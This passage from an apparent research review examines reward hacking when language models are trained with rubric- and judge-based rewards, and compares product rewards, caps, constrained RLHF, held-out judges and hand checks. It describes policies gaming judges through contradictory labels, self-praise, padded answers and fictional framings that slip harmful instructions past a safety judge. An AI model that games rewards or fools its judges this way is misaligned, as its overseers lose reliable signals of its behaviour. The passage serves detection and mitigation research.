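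In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) replaced a reward that was easy to hack with one that required outputs to pass several checks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to label a user's request as harmful or harmless and explain why, so that another model could read this advice before answering. Their first reward was based on matching keywords. One request asked for places that sell alcohol without checking ages, and the reward gave a high score to an output that labelled the request harmless but then explained why it was harmful.

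The new reward was 1 if a language model confirmed that the output had exactly one valid label, that the label was correct, and that the explanation agreed with both the label and a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. In the first six training steps, the keyword reward rose almost to 1.0, while the new reward stayed lower. Huang and colleagues take the rapid rise as a sign of hacking, though a model that already got most labels right could also score well on keywords.

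The change closed a loophole, but it doesn't show that conjunction was responsible, because the language model replaced keyword matching at the same time. A weighted sum that included the new consistency check might also have penalised the contradictory output.

The stricter reward did not guarantee good results either. When the harmless training requests resembled those from the earlier supervised stage, the model earned a nearly perfect reward but became less accurate on harmless requests in the final test. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by adding harmless data from new sources and balancing the categories.

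### Products and gates: bland, safe redirections

Under a product or a gate, a policy can earn the full safety score while being only as helpful as it must be to satisfy the helpfulness judge. Suppose the policy answers the question about the locked phone by sympathising, recommending regular backups and suggesting the manufacturer's website. This answer is fully safe, but its true helpfulness might be 0.2. If its tone leads the judge to score it 0.6, the product is 0.6, which beats the safe overview's 0.54. The two answers tie under the gate.

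Overrating helpfulness by 0.4 raises the product by the full 0.4 because the safety score is 1. With equal weights, the reward would rise by only 0.2.

There is little direct evidence of this hack under a product reward. OpenAI's safe-completions reward gives credit for constructive alternatives, which could encourage the hack. But human reviewers usually found the resulting model at least as helpful as the refusal-trained one, so the hack can't have badly inflated the judge's scores overall.

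Under protocol-level rubrics, which sum gated groups, a policy can move from a hack that takes little effort to one that takes more. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned 32% as much as adding real but unrequested material under the weighted sum, but only 6% as much under protocol-level rubrics. The unrequested material still earned a reward because credit from different groups adds up. Answers grew from an average of 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after.

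### Does it help that every judge must be satisfied?

One argument for conjunction is that satisfying every judge at once should be harder than exploiting one of them. This is true of hacks that trade one goal for another. An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit to an exceptionally useful answer that is harmful or an exceptionally safe refusal that is unhelpful.

But the policy needs to fool only one judge if its responses genuinely satisfy the others. For example, if a fictional framing makes the safety judge accept harmful instructions that really are helpful, the response earns the full reward under all the rules. Suppose that before training, 1% of a policy's responses are both helpful and safe, and another 2% are harmful ones that use this trick. With an all-or-nothing reward and β at 0.1, the best policy would pass more than 99% of the time, and two thirds of its passing responses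 would be harmful. That fraction would be higher if fewer of the initial responses were both helpful and safe.

Judges may also share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three outside judges rejected. Their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A policy that learns to exploit one judge may therefore have some success exploiting another.

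The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was to accept a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. With protocol-level rubrics, the judge gives one verdict on a whole group, which makes this mistake easy to make. A developer building a conjunction would avoid it by having the judge assess each requirement separately and combining the verdicts in code, though this takes more calls to the judge.

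A conjunctive reward makes it easier to act against a hack that the developer has already found. When a ten-item rubric is scored by averaging, failing a criterion against self-praise lowers the reward by 0.1, so self-praise still raises the total if it leads the judge to pass two criteria that the response would otherwise fail. Under an all-or-nothing reward, failing the self-praise criterion reduces the reward to zero. A developer can add a criterion against any known hack, and responses that use the hack will then get no reward, provided that the judge recognises it.

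### Capping each reward

A cap removes the incentive to push a score beyond a chosen point. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, the full unlocking instructions and the risky guide tied for first at 0.80. If helpfulness above 0.6 adds nothing to the reward, they fall to 0.48 and 0.56, and the safe overview ranks first at 0.66. The drawback is that training no longer rewards a more helpful overview. An all-or-nothing reward caps every score at its threshold, and the log-sigmoid sum has a similar but gradual effect.

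Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied how far to raise each reward before stopping. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety. As training raised either reward, this average rose at first and then fell. They call the point where it began to fall a proxy point.

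The turning points shifted when they considered both rewards together, because the rewards were correlated. They therefore estimated a joint target from several runs, then trained a new policy to

stay as close as possible to the original model, subject to each reward = its proxy point.

A Lagrange multiplier enforces each target. Because the target is an equality, the multiplier can become negative and push a score back down after it overshoots. A version that only required each reward to reach its target let the intent score keep rising and ended with slightly worse results.

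Over five runs, the equality version scored higher on the stand-in measure than ordinary training with fixed weights, with ten preliminary runs used to choose each method's settings. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse, so the method depends on finding the turning points accurately. Finding them requires some measurement of the quality the developer actually cares about, which for harmlessness would usually mean human ratings.

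Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run, which saved computation but sometimes found a suboptimal pair. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method as a baseline, replacing the two simpler scores with one reward model based on a language model.

### Held-out judges and fresh criteria

The training reward itself gives little warning of hacking. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was at or near its highest at the end. They compared it with the verdicts of three outside judges from different companies and calculated, every 25 steps,

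newly credited criteria that all three reject ÷ all newly credited criteria.

With the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. On HealthBench, the policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer watching the outside judges' scores could have stopped training before this decline.

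They also propose a check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. The probabilities with and without the rubric should converge as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. With only one training run per setting, this measure peaked in every run within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores. But those scores also used the rubric, so the check can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

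A held-out judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the measured loss of appropriateness was smaller with a judge related to the training judge than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Held-out criteria matter at least as much, because even DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings showed an improvement when it used criteria like those in training.

A policy can fool even a strong held-out judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B could find patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes a policy that fooled both the training judge and the reference judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Comparing the available judges will not expose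 an exploit that works on all of them.

Developers can also update the rubric as the policy changes, which He and colleagues did by hand when they added criteria against self-praise. Shan and Shao describe systems that do this automatically, but warn that updating the rubric and policy together can create feedback loops or let the criteria drift from their original purpose. A fixed set of held-out criteria would help detect such drift.

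### Checking high-scoring responses by hand

Hacked responses tend to be among the highest-scoring, so people can find them faster by reading the top responses than by reading a random sample. If 5% of the top responses use some trick, reading 60 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it. All-or-nothing rewards make this search harder because every passing response has the same score. A developer can instead read a random sample of the passing responses, or start with those on which two judges disagree.

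The checks have to begin early, because in the medical experiment with the weighted sum, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps. Other hacks take longer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a set-up for planting known biases in a judge and testing whether a policy finds them. *Checking the Checkers* summarises results of this kind, in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. An AI agent audited the training runs without seeing the judge and flagged all six hacked runs. Such an agent could choose which responses people read first, though a planted bias may be easier to spot than one that nobody designed.
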